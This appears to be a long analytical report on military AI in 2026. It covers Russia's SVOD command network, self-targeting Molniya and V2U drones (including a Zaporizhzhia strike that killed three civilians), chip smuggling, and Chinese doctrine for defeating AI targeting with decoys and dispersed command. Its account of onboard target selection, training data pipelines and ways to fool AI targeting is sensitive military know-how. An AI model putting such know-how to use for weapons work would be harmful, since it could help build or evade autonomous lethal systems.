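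On 16 July 2026, Major General Konstantin Nechaev, who commands a formation in the Centre grouping, told Belousov during an inspection of the grouping that ten months of combat trials had produced an "automated system of fire". Nechaev also said that everyone in the units using SVOD spoke of it "only positively", according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. Life.ru, a Russian tabloid site, reports that the system quickly sends target coordinates to artillery crews and strike-drone operators.

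These claims deserve caution because a general was reporting success to his minister during an inspection, and the ministry then published his remarks. He gave no figures for speed, accuracy or targets hit, and new systems rarely satisfy all their users. His description also seems at odds with Shcherbinin's later account of a system that mainly collects and displays information. The two accounts are compatible if "automated" means that coordinates reach the gun without being read out over the radio, while a commander still chooses the target and the weapon. Nechaev's formation may also be well ahead of the others, since it was among the first to get SVOD.

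SVOD could also fail for the same reason as its predecessor. NATO C2COE warns that if SVOD depends on central servers and fast data links, jamming, hacking or an overloaded network could quickly remove its advantage. Shcherbinin himself said that Ukraine was using AI agents against Russian information systems, according to TASS's *Ukraine uses AI to interfere with Russian military systems*. He gave no examples, but a network that shows every unit's radars on one map is an obvious target.

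### The air-defence deadline

On 29 June 2026, Belousov told military correspondents in Moscow that the ministry had to complete seven projects by the end of the year. Mail.ru describes them as digitalisation projects. Press accounts of the meeting do not list all seven, but one was AI decision support for air defence. According to the TASS report carried by Nezavisimaya Gazeta, the ministry was working on it with "at least one" civilian company, and Belousov said the result was due by November.

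The ministry had begun preparing in April, when it started linking its air-defence units in a single information system. According to *«Витрина данных» и мобильные группы* (2026), Rossiyskaya Gazeta's report of the meeting, commanders of combat vehicles receive tablets that connect them to radars, command posts and mobile fire groups, the small teams that hunt drones with interceptor drones and other weapons. Belousov had imposed a strict rule on the radar operators that a radar not visible in the shared system counts as nonexistent.

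A shared radar picture is valuable against the kind of raid that PRISMA plans. Suppose a drone slips between two radars and a third picks it up 50 kilometres further on. If the radars report separately, the third crew sees a new object and has to work out what it is and where it is going. With a shared picture, software can join the tracks, estimate the drone's path and suggest which mobile group can reach it in time. The published accounts do not specify which of these tasks the ministry's AI will perform. Belousov said that other new software, which the ministry was introducing from the lowest units upwards, would help commanders detect targets, see the whole situation and control the fight.

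The November deadline has passed, and the ministry does not appear to have announced that it was met. Shcherbinin said in his interview that some AI systems for analysing the situation and supporting command were in combat testing, but Kommersant's summary does not connect them with air defence. A prototype in testing might count as "the result", since Belousov did not define the word in the remarks that TASS quoted. The ministry said publicly that SVOD had met its deadline, so its silence here may mean a delay. The ministry may also not want Ukraine to know how Russia's air defences work.

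A different system, Strela, came to light on 30 November. TASS's *Russia tests Strela AI-powered guidance system for countering drones* reports that a Chechen design bureau has tested it as an aiming aid for mobile air-defence teams. A gunner has to fire ahead of a moving drone so that the bullet hits it. Strela's neural network calculates where to aim from the drone's distance and movement and the bullet's speed.

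Strela helps one gunner hit one drone and does not advise a commander on how to use many units. It has not yet undergone combat trials, and the bureau was advertising for government partners, so it is very unlikely to be the ministry's project. The bureau said that similar devices had existed in the United States and Israel for years and that its own was cheaper. That is a clearer case of following a foreign example than anything known about the ministry's air-defence software.

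### Is Russia answering American AI?

In October 2026 the Russian military analyst Alexei Leonkov told Sputnik, a state outlet for foreign audiences, that companies "such as Palantir and Anthropic" had supplied systems that Russia's adversary was testing against Iran and "of course, against us". Sputnik's *Russian Military's AI Integration Work Is Tit-for-Tat Response to NATO's Experiments* presented this testing as the reason Russia builds military AI. Leonkov was commenting on a new Russian centre for training AI for drones, and he named SVOD as an example of Russia's existing experience.

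Leonkov is right that Palantir is present in Ukraine and that Anthropic's Claude was used in the war on Iran. But he offered no evidence that Anthropic's software had been used against Russian troops, and the public accounts of Ukrainian targeting described above do not mention it. He is also a commentator, not an official, so he cannot establish why the ministry ordered a system. State media have an obvious reason to prefer his version, since it presents Russia's military AI as self-defence against NATO. The interview is therefore better evidence of how Russia wants foreigners to see its programmes than of how they began.

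Shcherbinin's words carry more weight because he oversees the ministry's digital work. Asked about software that combines intelligence and recommends targets, he named Palantir and the American arms company Anduril as examples, then said, "We are also working in this direction", as translated in TASS's *Russian Defense Ministry testing out AI on battlefield*. He described software that would identify objects, find connections between them and recommend a weapon according to its speed, range, accuracy and cost, which is close to what Maven does. His answer shows that the ministry uses American companies as a point of comparison, but not that they caused the work. Shcherbinin also pointed out that both sides in Ukraine already use such systems, and Kommersant's summary does not mention Iran.

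The two main command tools, Glaz/Groza and SVOD, both predate the Iran war, so the war cannot have prompted them. Glaz/Groza dates from 2023 and reached its first units by early 2024, which was also before Palantir announced its work with Claude. SVOD has been in development since 2024. Palantir was in Ukraine before either project began, so it could in theory have prompted both, but their known history suggests more ordinary needs. Volunteers designed Glaz/Groza to correct artillery and mortar fire. SVOD is a second attempt at a tactical network after the first failed, and Russians most often compare it with Delta.

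SVOD's schedule from before the Iran war is public, so it also offers a better test than any of the Chinese programmes of whether the war sped up development. In August 2025 Belousov planned trials from September to November, followed by expansion to every grouping. United24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called "Svod"* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Forbes article from January, reported that testing had ended in December and that the first deployment was due in April. Belousov also set the deadline of September 2026 for all six groupings in December. The ministry says it met that deadline but does not claim to have finished early. If the strikes on Iran had made SVOD more urgent, they would probably have led to an earlier deadline or a larger order, and neither is visible. SVOD could still have received extra money without outsiders noticing.

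The air-defence network is the only project here that began after the first strikes on Iran, but its timing fits a response to Ukrainian raids at least as well as a response to that war. Just before April, Ukraine had begun regularly reporting hits on targets more than 1,500 kilometres from the front, and Belousov explained the work as protection against drones. Teslova (2026), reporting his remarks for the Turkish agency Anadolu, quotes no comparison with Iran or with American AI. On the morning he spoke, Nezavisimaya Gazeta's news feed carried a report that Russia had shot down 209 Ukrainian drones overnight, and raids on that scale were reason enough to connect the country's radars.

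If Fedorov is right that Palantir helps to plan some of these attacks, American software may have affected how quickly Russia has to adapt. Russia would need to stop the drones even if Ukrainian officers planned every route by hand, but software that learns from each raid could shorten the time before the next one exploits a new gap. Belousov said the drone threat was already changing every two or three months, and Palantir's tools may be partly responsible for that pace.

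Russian developers also adapt freely available foreign models for military use, including Meta's Llama, France's Mistral and China's Qwen, according to CSIS. They run these models on their own closed networks, much as Chinese military researchers do. Adapting existing models saves Russia the cost of training large ones from scratch, which is a reason to do it regardless of how Moscow viewed the war on Iran.

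## Russian drones that choose their own targets

With SVOD and Russia's other command software, a person makes the final decision to fire. But a small attack drone may lose contact with its pilot in the last seconds of its flight, because both armies in Ukraine jam the radio links. This jamming explains better than any American example why Russian engineers are putting AI on the drone itself.

### Jamming and the ways around it

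Jammers block the pilot's commands and the drone's video signal with radio noise. From about mid-2023, developers on both sides worked on machine vision, the image recognition used for terminal guidance. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) identifies the Lancet-3 as the first Russian drone to use machine vision, in the second half of 2023.

The early versions often failed. Footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet locking on to an armoured vehicle, swerving at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years still called it "raw". The drones lost moving targets, and the cameras on small quadcopters could not recognise anything at 500 metres. The technology worked better on fixed-wing drones.

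Both sides therefore put much of their effort into a simpler remedy, controlling the drone through a long fibre-optic cable that nobody can jam. But the cable's weight reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry and shortens its flight. In June 2025 the institute concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature.

Jamming is the main reason for putting AI on drones. Another is that pilots are scarce and in danger. They have become major targets, according to Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of a New York Times investigation. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* says Ukraine is running out of soldiers and Russia's losses are starting to look high relative to its recruitment. A drone that finds its own target needs no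 pilot during the flight, so a small crew could launch many.

### From following a target to choosing one

Most Russian drones with AI still have only terminal guidance. The best example is the Molniya, a small foam and plywood plane that volunteers designed in garage workshops. The state paid for mass production once the plane had worked in combat. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, every mass-produced version has terminal guidance. The software follows a high-contrast moving shape but cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor.

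Russia was not yet using terminal guidance at scale in June 2025, but within months it was doing so on the Molniya, a very cheap drone. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model and 400 Lancets. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, compared with around $50,000 for a Lancet.

More advanced claims are harder to check. The Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, says the drone has hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, which suggested that software was steering the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

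The V2U, another small fixed-wing drone, seems to be more autonomous. In May 2025 a Ukrainian radio expert described a group of six Russian drones with differently coloured wings, apparently so they could recognise each other by sight. The description closely matches the V2U. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, and they could find and attack targets without an operator's approval. CSIS concludes that the V2U is probably a fully autonomous weapon already used in combat.

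The evidence that Russia's V2U drones choose their own targets is stronger for late 2025 than for that spring. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-network modems, so an operator could have been involved, but those from October and November had no modem or any other link. The most striking incident CSIS describes happened earlier, in May 2025, when seven V2Us left their planned route, circled over a gathering of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. An operator may have redirected them. Ukrainian air-defence experts cited by Antena 3 say the V2U's self-targeting tests took place only a few months before May 2026, and that some covered only the last stretch of flight. They say Russia began testing similar AI on the Molniya in May 2026.

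| Drone | What a person chooses | What the software does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet | The target | Helps with the final approach | Good, but its role against fast targets is disputed |
| Standard Molniya | The target | Follows it if the link breaks | Good |
| V2U | A planned mission | Reportedly finds and selects targets | Captured drones without any link; behaviour partly inferred |
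| Test version of the Molniya | A site, such as a fuel station | Reportedly selects an object there | Captured hardware, and code that Ukrainian experts examined |

Russian officials have publicly described only the less autonomous functions. On 29 June 2026 Belousov said that Russian drones used AI to recognise objects, lock on to targets and navigate, according to the defence ministry's television channel, Zvezda (2026). Recognising objects is a step towards selecting targets, but he did not say that any drone selected targets without a pilot.

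### New units and a shared store of combat video

In December 2025 Belousov said that the first deliveries of drones with automatic target hold and autonomous navigation had begun that year, and that their number would multiply in 2026 (Lenta.ru, 2025). The Lancet had already been using machine vision for two years, so he was probably talking about newer models or the ministry's own orders.

At a ministry meeting in July 2026, his deputy Alexei Krivoruchko said that drone deliveries in the first half of the year were more than double the 2025 level. Kommersant noted that he gave no absolute numbers, and he did not say how many of the drones had AI. The increase roughly fits the plan from December, before the war on Iran, so it does not show that the war sped anything up.

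Russia has also reorganised the operators of these drones. In August 2024 the ministry set up Rubicon, an elite drone unit whose operators also train others along the front. Rubicon became the leading unit of the Unmanned Systems Forces, a new branch that President Vladimir Putin formally created in the autumn of 2025. In *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service expects the reform to produce around 190 battalions across the armed forces, most of them with aerial drones. The service thinks the new branch is meant to bring the many improvised wartime units under central control and give them common tactics. How fast the branch grows depends on the war in Ukraine.

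Central control could also help Russia train its AI, because footage is much more useful when units record it the same way and send it to one place. The technology site CNews (2026) reports that drone units have been joining a ministry system for analysing their missions since May 2025. On 16 July 2026 Belousov announced that the ministry had created a "data showcase" that drone makers could use to train neural networks. He stressed that drones must process their data on board and admitted that this was technically difficult.

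On 12 October the ministry announced a service that appears to be the working version of this showcase, though the statement carried by Interfax (2026) does not use the name. More than 40 organisations had connected to the service. They can access prepared video of drone missions, including attacks by FPV drones, which pilots fly using a live view from the drone's camera.

The service also has a common classifier, a standard set of categories for labelling what appears in the video, which lets the ministry combine labels from different companies. Without it, if one company labelled a vehicle "truck" and another labelled the same type "supply vehicle", a network trained on both sets would learn a distinction that does not exist.

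Developers then upload their results, which are probably labelled images rather than finished programs, since the ministry calls them a body of data. The service checks that the uploads are complete and in the right format, and the ministry uses the combined data to create and train its own networks. The ministry therefore benefits from the labelling work of dozens of organisations and depends less on any one supplier.

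The announcement leaves the quality of the data unclear. A check for completeness and format would not catch an ambulance labelled as an army truck. Footage of attacks also mostly shows things that pilots decided to hit, whereas a drone that selects its own targets needs many examples of things it should not hit. The ministry may have added such examples, but it did not mention any.

The service does address a weakness that the Institute for the Study of War identified in 2025. The institute thought that Russia would need a large shared system for storing and analysing front-line data before it could train drones to tell targets apart, and that Delta, Ukraine's shared battlefield system, gave Kyiv an advantage. Russia is following Ukraine on this point, and Ukraine is also opening its data to others. In May 2026 Fedorov, then defence minister, met Palantir's chief executive and said that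 partners could train their models on real data from the war, according to The Insider.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a fuel station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city 14 kilometres from the front. It failed to get past an apartment building next to the station, hit a wall and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

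In August The New York Times reported that Ukrainian investigators believe nobody was steering the drone. They say operators sent it to that station and left the onboard software to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

The drone was a Molniya, flying in a group of about six, and Ukrainian air-defence officials detected no radio signals from any of them. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news site, lists the physical evidence from this and other Molniya strikes on the city. The drones had cameras but no antenna for contact with an operator. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small commercial computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Russia had not encrypted the data on the modules, so investigators could read it. They say they found pictures of the terrain, which would help the drones stay on course, and code showing which types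 of object the drones were trained to recognise and attack.

The evidence varies in strength. The missing antenna rules out radio control, but a drone without one could follow a programmed route. According to the New York Times account, as relayed by Antena 3, such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip. But a drone that follows its route by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground also needs a capable processor. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the module the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but it only shows that a drone could run such software. The code is better evidence that the drone was built to choose targets, provided the investigators read it correctly.

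Everyone reported to have examined the code is Ukrainian. Independent confirmation covers only the hardware in two unexploded drones. New York Times reporters saw and photographed the drones' modules, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. According to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, those two drones came from earlier attacks. Meduza points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

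Still, the fatal drone was probably running the same software. It was the same model, it flew in a silent group, and the attack came in waves like others that Ukraine had identified as tests since May. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* also reports that investigators recovered modules from this attack. The drone's target is less certain, because it crashed before reaching the station and the idea that it was aiming at the propane tanks is an inference from the code.

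Bondar said that, if confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians. CSIS, where she works, had written in April that Russia was still developing the V2U despite civilian casualties. Such drones may therefore have killed civilians before the July strike, but without leaving as much physical evidence.

### Did a person select the target?

On one reading, the operators chose the target, a fuel station, and the software only decided which part of it to hit, much as an anti-ship missile might aim for the middle of a ship. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon as a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to follow certain objects. This makes it sound less independent than Zaporizhzhia's air-defence commander did in comparing it to the film *Terminator*.

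But a fuel station contains many objects, and people come and go. The operators could not know at launch who would be standing beside the tanks when the drone arrived, and without a link they could not call it off. If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon because, like Israel's Harpy, it selected its target after launch without further human choice.

The further the software was allowed to search, the less the operators decided. If it could attack only tanks within 50 metres of a chosen point, the operators would have decided nearly everything. If it could search a kilometre in every direction, it might find gas cylinders behind a restaurant or outside a house that nobody had chosen as targets. The published accounts do not specify what limits, if any, the software had.

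The three deaths are also weak evidence about whether the drone could recognise targets properly. It killed people because it hit a building on the way, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates might have hit the same building. If the account of the programmed destination is right, people in the Russian forces had already decided to attack a civilian fuel station.

Ukraine is testing similar weapons. In May 2025, its startups were testing an AI "mothership", a drone that carries two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres and reportedly finds targets by itself. In an interview at the end of July 2026, shortly after his dismissal as defence minister, Fedorov said that Ukraine had spent recent months testing a fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea. He said that it had attacked fuel depots and military equipment and had killed no civilians.

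His statement is good evidence that the tests took place, since a former minister had little to gain by inventing them. The claim about casualties is harder to check in occupied territory. The two sides seem to have reached this stage within months of each other, under similar pressure from jamming.

### Imported chips and missing engineers

Russia depends on foreign electronics for these drones. In a Ukrainian database of parts recovered from Russian weapons, CSIS identified 705 drone parts that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. US-based companies made about 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory units. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of all 705 parts. The count includes any processor that could in theory run AI, so it doesn't show how many Russian drones are autonomous.

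China matters more as a route for restricted chips than as a manufacturer. CSIS calls it the main channel for them, and Ukrainian authorities say about 60 percent of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China, according to The Insider. Nvidia says it does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia but cannot track what resellers do. In August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding one in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. The Orin was made in March 2025, well after the export restrictions began.

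The Ukrainian news site Censor.net (2026) reports that a circuit board in one recovered device was marked "Made in China", but that nobody knows how the computers reached Russia. The mark may be of little help in tracing the route, since the Nvidia module in the V2U sits on a Chinese-made board.

The restrictions probably limit the number of drones Russia can equip more than its experiments. At the September 2025 rate of 2,200 launches a month, Russia would need about 26,000 modules a year to put one in every Molniya-2, and smugglers could plausibly supply that many. A senior Russian official has said industry can make more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, and equipping them all would take over five million modules a year. Price also limits the number, because a module costing a few hundred dollars could double the cost of the cheapest Molniya.

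Russia may find skilled people harder to replace than chips. The war has driven technical specialists abroad and led foreign technology companies to leave. The government wants 15,500 AI specialists to graduate each year by 2030, up from about 3,000 in 2022, but new graduates will not quickly make up for the loss of experienced engineers. The Institute for the Study of War also warned in 2025 that the Kremlin's growing control could stifle the volunteer developers behind much of Russia's drone innovation. State money did help one volunteer design, the Molniya, to spread, but too much control may still discourage new designs.

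In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) argues that Russia has become a leader in applying machine learning to war despite lagging in the most advanced general AI. Part of this argument is convincing, namely that a country can be weak in general AI and still build effective military AI. A drone that looks for fuel tanks does not need to hold a conversation or write software. Its developers can adapt a freely available image-recognition network, train it on combat video, which Russia has plenty of, and run it on a cheap computer. They can also test it in combat every week, which Russia has been willing to do over a city.

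Calling Russia a leader overstates the evidence, however. Ukraine was testing comparable weapons at about the same time, and no public comparison shows which country's weapons recognise targets more reliably. A focus on military uses does not guarantee success either. Kronshtadt, a Russian drone company, promoted AI-controlled swarms from 2021, but no use of them in combat has been confirmed, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. If Russia was the first to kill civilians with a self-targeting drone, that may reflect where it chose to test the drone more than the quality of its software.

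## Countering AI targeting without copying it

The jamming in Ukraine made each side's drones less useful without giving either army a better one. This is a countermeasure, whereas matching a rival means acquiring a similar capability. For AI targeting, that would be something like Maven, with the sensors, data and trained staff behind it. A state that wants only to counter Maven can move its launchers more often or build plywood copies of them. China can afford both the plywood decoys and a system like Maven, but many states can afford only the decoys.

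### What Chinese authors propose

Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, the researchers who saw "systems competition" in the Iran war, call the weaker side's way of fighting "systems guerrilla warfare", according to Breaking Defense. The phrase echoes "People's War", Mao Zedong's guerrilla theory of the 1930s. ISW's *China-Taiwan Update* of 4 September 2026 notes that PLA writers still discuss the theory and how to adapt it to modern conditions.

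Tian and Wang emphasize dispersed command with backup nodes. If one headquarters directs twenty missile batteries and software finds it by its radio traffic, a single strike could silence all twenty. If three smaller posts can each take over, the attacker has to find and hit all of them at about the same time. Zhang Chang'en, Zhong Zifan and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology address a related problem in *基于双层优化的杀伤链动态重构方法设计* (2026), which proposes a way to rebuild a kill chain after an attack or a malfunction knocks out some of its units. That would help the PLA withstand American strikes on its network and carry out its own strikes.

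Iran tried a version of dispersed command. In Xinmin Weekly (2026), a Chinese magazine, the Middle East scholar Sun Degang calls it "mosaic-style" decentralisation. Iran's top command used to write the orders, and units carried them out. After 28 February it set only the overall aims and let units choose their own tactics and when to hit back. This helps explain why Iran kept firing after the opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Dispersing command did not save most of the launchers, since launches fell steeply after the first four days.

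The PLA might find this harder than Iran did. A battery commander who has lost contact with headquarters needs permission in advance to act alone, and Xi may not want to give it to officers he seems to distrust.

Other researchers at the Academy of Military Science note that both deceptive data and stale data, like the record that probably led to the Minab strike, can undermine AI-assisted targeting. A defender can make a record stale on purpose by moving a launcher after a satellite has passed, or create a false one by leaving a decoy in its place.

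How much decoys cost the attacker depends on the weapons it has to use. Suppose a country hides ten real launchers among forty decoys and the attacker's software cannot tell them apart. If the attacker uses long-range missiles at $3.5 million each, as the United States did early in the Iran war, it wastes $140 million on the decoys. With guided bombs costing less than $100,000 each, it wastes under $4 million. Decoys are therefore worth far more to a country whose air defences can keep bombers at a distance. China's air defences might be able to do that, though Iran's could not after the first week or so of the war.

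Another theme is the use of cheap weapons in large numbers. Tian and Wang highlighted how Iran used cheap drones to deplete much more expensive interceptors. Chen Wenxin made the same point about American Patriot and THAAD missiles. He works at CICIR, a think tank linked to China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security.

The targeting software could probably keep up with large numbers of targets. If Maven can process 5,000 targets a day, as the Washington Post reported, it can handle a thousand extra drone launchers. Destroying them would strain the attacker's supply of aircraft and bombs, and the defender can tolerate losing many launchers.

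Chinese interest in this kind of attrition predates the Iran war. A Chinese study in 2025 modelled Israel's Iron Dome under increasingly dense rocket fire, and Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2026) reported in early February that the PLA was publicising its training with drones and counter-drone weapons. But the PLA may not be acquiring what its own writers recommend. ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) warns that the PLA may be preparing for high-tech unmanned warfare that fits poorly with cheap attrition, although ISW accepts that this approach may prove better over time.

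The most aggressive proposals concern infrastructure. Zhao Lei and Liu Ning of the National Defence University argued in Guangming Daily on 12 April that modern war ties the kill chain to the supply chain. They listed targets whose loss would weaken a whole force, including airfields, ports, warehouses, pipelines, power infrastructure and data centres. In May a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security published a report on "infrastructure warfare" that paid particular attention to commercial cloud and data centres. The think tank reasoned that as AI does more to collect intelligence, identify targets and support precision strikes, the buildings it runs in become physical targets.

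The reasoning is sound, but the strikes might achieve less than the report implies. Cloud companies usually keep copies of important data in several places, so losing one data centre would probably slow a targeting system rather than stop it. Many data centres are also far from any likely battlefield, and hitting one in Virginia would mean attacking the American mainland. Attacks on supply chains can hurt the attacker too. The Iran war disrupted Qatar's supply of liquid helium, which chipmakers need. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Iran War* describes the resulting pressure as a shared crisis for the American and Chinese AI industries.

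### Tracking American forces with commercial data

A force has to find a network's nodes before it can attack them. Around the start of the Iran war, two small companies in Hangzhou, MizarVision and Jing'an Technology, advertised that they could find American forces by using AI and data that anyone can obtain.

MizarVision, founded in 2021, has fewer than 200 employees and no satellites, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Cibles américaines* (2026). It collects satellite images, and its software labels the aircraft, ships and air defences in them. FlightGlobal's *Chinese intelligence company tracking US military assets during Iran operations* lists what MizarVision posted in the last days before the war. On 26 February the company showed both American aircraft carriers in the region and the runway at Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean. On 27 February it counted eleven F-22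 fighters at Ovda air base in Israel. It also identified seven E-3 radar planes at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia.

On 28 February MizarVision combined images with flight-tracking software to look for the carrier Abraham Lincoln. It followed a Navy patrol plane from Bahrain to part of the Arabian Sea and concluded that the plane was probably protecting the carrier. This is a clever use of public data, but it gives only the carrier's rough location, and a carrier moving at 30 knots can travel 55 kilometres in an hour.

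Nobody has established where all the images came from. A group attached to Peking University said the sharpest, which show details about 30 centimetres across, came from American and European satellites. *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, includes denials from the American companies Vantor, formerly Maxar, which said it sells no imagery to Chinese entities, and Planet Labs, which said it had checked that the wartime images were not from its satellites. MizarVision itself said Chinese satellites had photographed the F-22s in Israel.

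On 2 March Jing'an claimed that its system had tracked four of the B-2 stealth bombers that attacked Iran and had intercepted their voice communications. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks, found that aviation enthusiasts had posted the same audio on X the day before. B-2 crews use the radio during take-off and landing, so a recording of them is not evidence that anyone tracked the aircraft to Iran. Joseph Wen, a Taiwan-based specialist in open-source intelligence, thought Jing'an had probably estimated the route from past operations. Jing'an deleted the post and later published a version without the interception claim.

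Jing'an had commercial reasons to exaggerate. It lists the PLA and the arms maker Norinco as clients, and it has received local subsidies and money from a state-owned investor. Drew Thompson, a former Pentagon official, told Kharon that such support makes a company "government-savvy" without necessarily making it good at technology. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggested to the Post that Chinese intelligence was under pressure after the American raid in Venezuela caught Beijing off guard, and that boasts by private companies were one way to respond. MizarVision says it was tracking the American build-up months before that raid, but even if that is true, tracking ships is much easier than predicting when they will act.

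### Did the tracking help Iran?

American intelligence thinks MizarVision's posts did help. *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran* (Zwartz and Calderwood 2026), a report for Australia's ABC, cites a source in the Defense Intelligence Agency who said that the Revolutionary Guards were monitoring the images and that the labels would have helped them rank targets. The source said Iran had then attacked both the bases and specific equipment that the company had identified. A second American official confirmed the assessment. Iran hit Prince Sultan less than 48 hours after MizarVision's post of 27 February, and an American service member wounded there later died.

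China's foreign ministry replied that the images came from open sources and that publishing them was routine market practice. It accused "certain entities" of maliciously linking the war to China. In its reply, the ministry did not address whether Iran used the images.

The timing of the attack is weak evidence that the images helped Iran, which would have targeted a large American base in Saudi Arabia without them. A recent image could show where on the base the radar planes were parked, but only until they moved. The February images were a month old by late March, the date of a photograph that shows a damaged E-3 at Prince Sultan. MizarVision kept posting during the war, so newer images may have helped.

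Some commentators made much stronger claims. A person familiar with MizarVision's platform told the Post that it has no real-time access to American imaging sources, yet Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute called the images "real-time battlefield information", according to Dagens. Gus McLachlan, a retired Australian general, warned that the technology could enable strikes on targets smaller than a square metre, but that accuracy would also depend on the weapon's guidance, not just a sharp picture.

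Iran also had a better source, the Chinese-built satellite TEE-01B. The Irish Times' *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026) carries a Financial Times investigation based on leaked Iranian military documents. They show that the Revolutionary Guards agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of the satellite, which the Chinese company Earth Eye had built and launched. It photographed Prince Sultan Air Base on 13, 14 and 15 March. On 14 March President Trump confirmed that Iran had hit American planes there. Ifri (2026), a French research institute, says Iran used the satellite to choose targets and to assess the damage afterwards, and the dates fit both uses.

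Iran's best military satellite before TEE-01B showed details about 5 metres across, so an E-3, which is some 46 metres long, would be about nine pixels long in its images. TEE-01B has a resolution of about half a metre, which makes the same plane about 90 pixels long, enough to recognise it and perhaps see damage. Iran could also operate TEE-01B through a Chinese company's ground stations in other countries, which the United States and Israel could not easily bomb. Beijing dismissed the story as untrue, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports*.

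American sanctions reflect the same difference in the evidence. On 8 May the U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accused Earth Eye of providing satellite imagery to Iran, and another company, Chang Guang, of collecting images at Iran's request. It accused MizarVision only of publishing images of American military activity.

Russia may also have helped. The Post had earlier reported that Moscow was giving Iran targeting information, though The Space Review says it is unclear how much imagery, if any, Russia provided. Because the images could have come from several sources, outsiders cannot link a particular strike to a particular image. The Chinese-built satellite very likely gave Iran real help, but its main advantage was a better camera, not AI. MizarVision's labels may have saved Iranian analysts some work, especially in the first days.

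### What China and Russia learn from each other

Unlike China, Russia has years of experience fighting an army that uses drones and AI. ISW finds that the PLA has taken particular interest in Rubicon, the elite Russian drone unit. Rubicon both supports troops at the front and directs research and development, so its engineers can quickly learn what failed.

In May Reuters reported, citing three European intelligence agencies and documents it had seen, that the PLA had also secretly trained about 200 Russian soldiers in China in late 2025, mostly in drone warfare. The Kyiv Independent's *China secretly trained Russian soldiers who later fought in Ukraine, Reuters reports* adds that senior officers from both countries had signed an agreement for the training. The German newspaper Welt, as relayed by the Ukrainian site 24 Kanal, reported that the trainees included members of Rubicon. The courses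 covered drones, electronic defences against them and combat simulation. Welt also reported that about 600 Chinese soldiers had trained in Russia in 2025, and that the two countries were exchanging information about Western weapons captured in Ukraine, including Patriot. RBC-Ukraine reported that China denied the secret training.

Some of this cooperation comes close to AI targeting. At Russia's Centre-2026 exercise this autumn, drone swarms passed target information to ground troops, according to InternetUA's summary of a Telegraph report citing Chinese state media. The Chinese company Jiangxi Guangbo has been offering AI-guided interceptor drones to the Russian military, according to The Insider's *Chinese firm markets AI-guided interceptor drones and long-range fiber-optic systems* (2026), but a company's sales offer does not show that the two governments are developing AI together.

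There is less evidence of joint research. *A Marriage of Convenience?* (Maggard, 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, includes a case on drone-swarm launchers involving Norinco and the Russian rocket maker Splav. Maggard treats the automation of unmanned systems as a longer-term field, in which joint academic papers show contact between Chinese and Russian researchers. He also finds that Beijing appears to limit weapons cooperation that does not serve its own technological ambitions, and that it needs Western markets and technology more than it needs Russia.

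Russia's store of labelled combat video is probably the most valuable thing it could give China's AI developers. No public evidence shows that Russia has shared this video, or that the two countries share targeting software. Russia has a reason to withhold the video because it is one of its few military assets that China cannot easily produce. Current exchanges probably help the PLA more with tactics, and with learning which Western weapons can be jammed or deceived, than with building its own version of Maven.

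### Do countermeasures slow the race?

If decoys and dispersed headquarters made AI targeting much less effective, China would in principle have less reason to hurry to match it, and the United States would have less reason to expand it. These passive measures also don't directly threaten anyone.

So far, countermeasures have mostly led to further adaptation. Jamming in Ukraine pushed both sides to put AI on the drones themselves. After an outdated record apparently led to the Minab strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that look for contradictory intelligence. These tools would also make it harder for an enemy to fool the system with old data. In July, Chinese state television showed air-defence units practising against low, slow targets resembling long-range attack drones.

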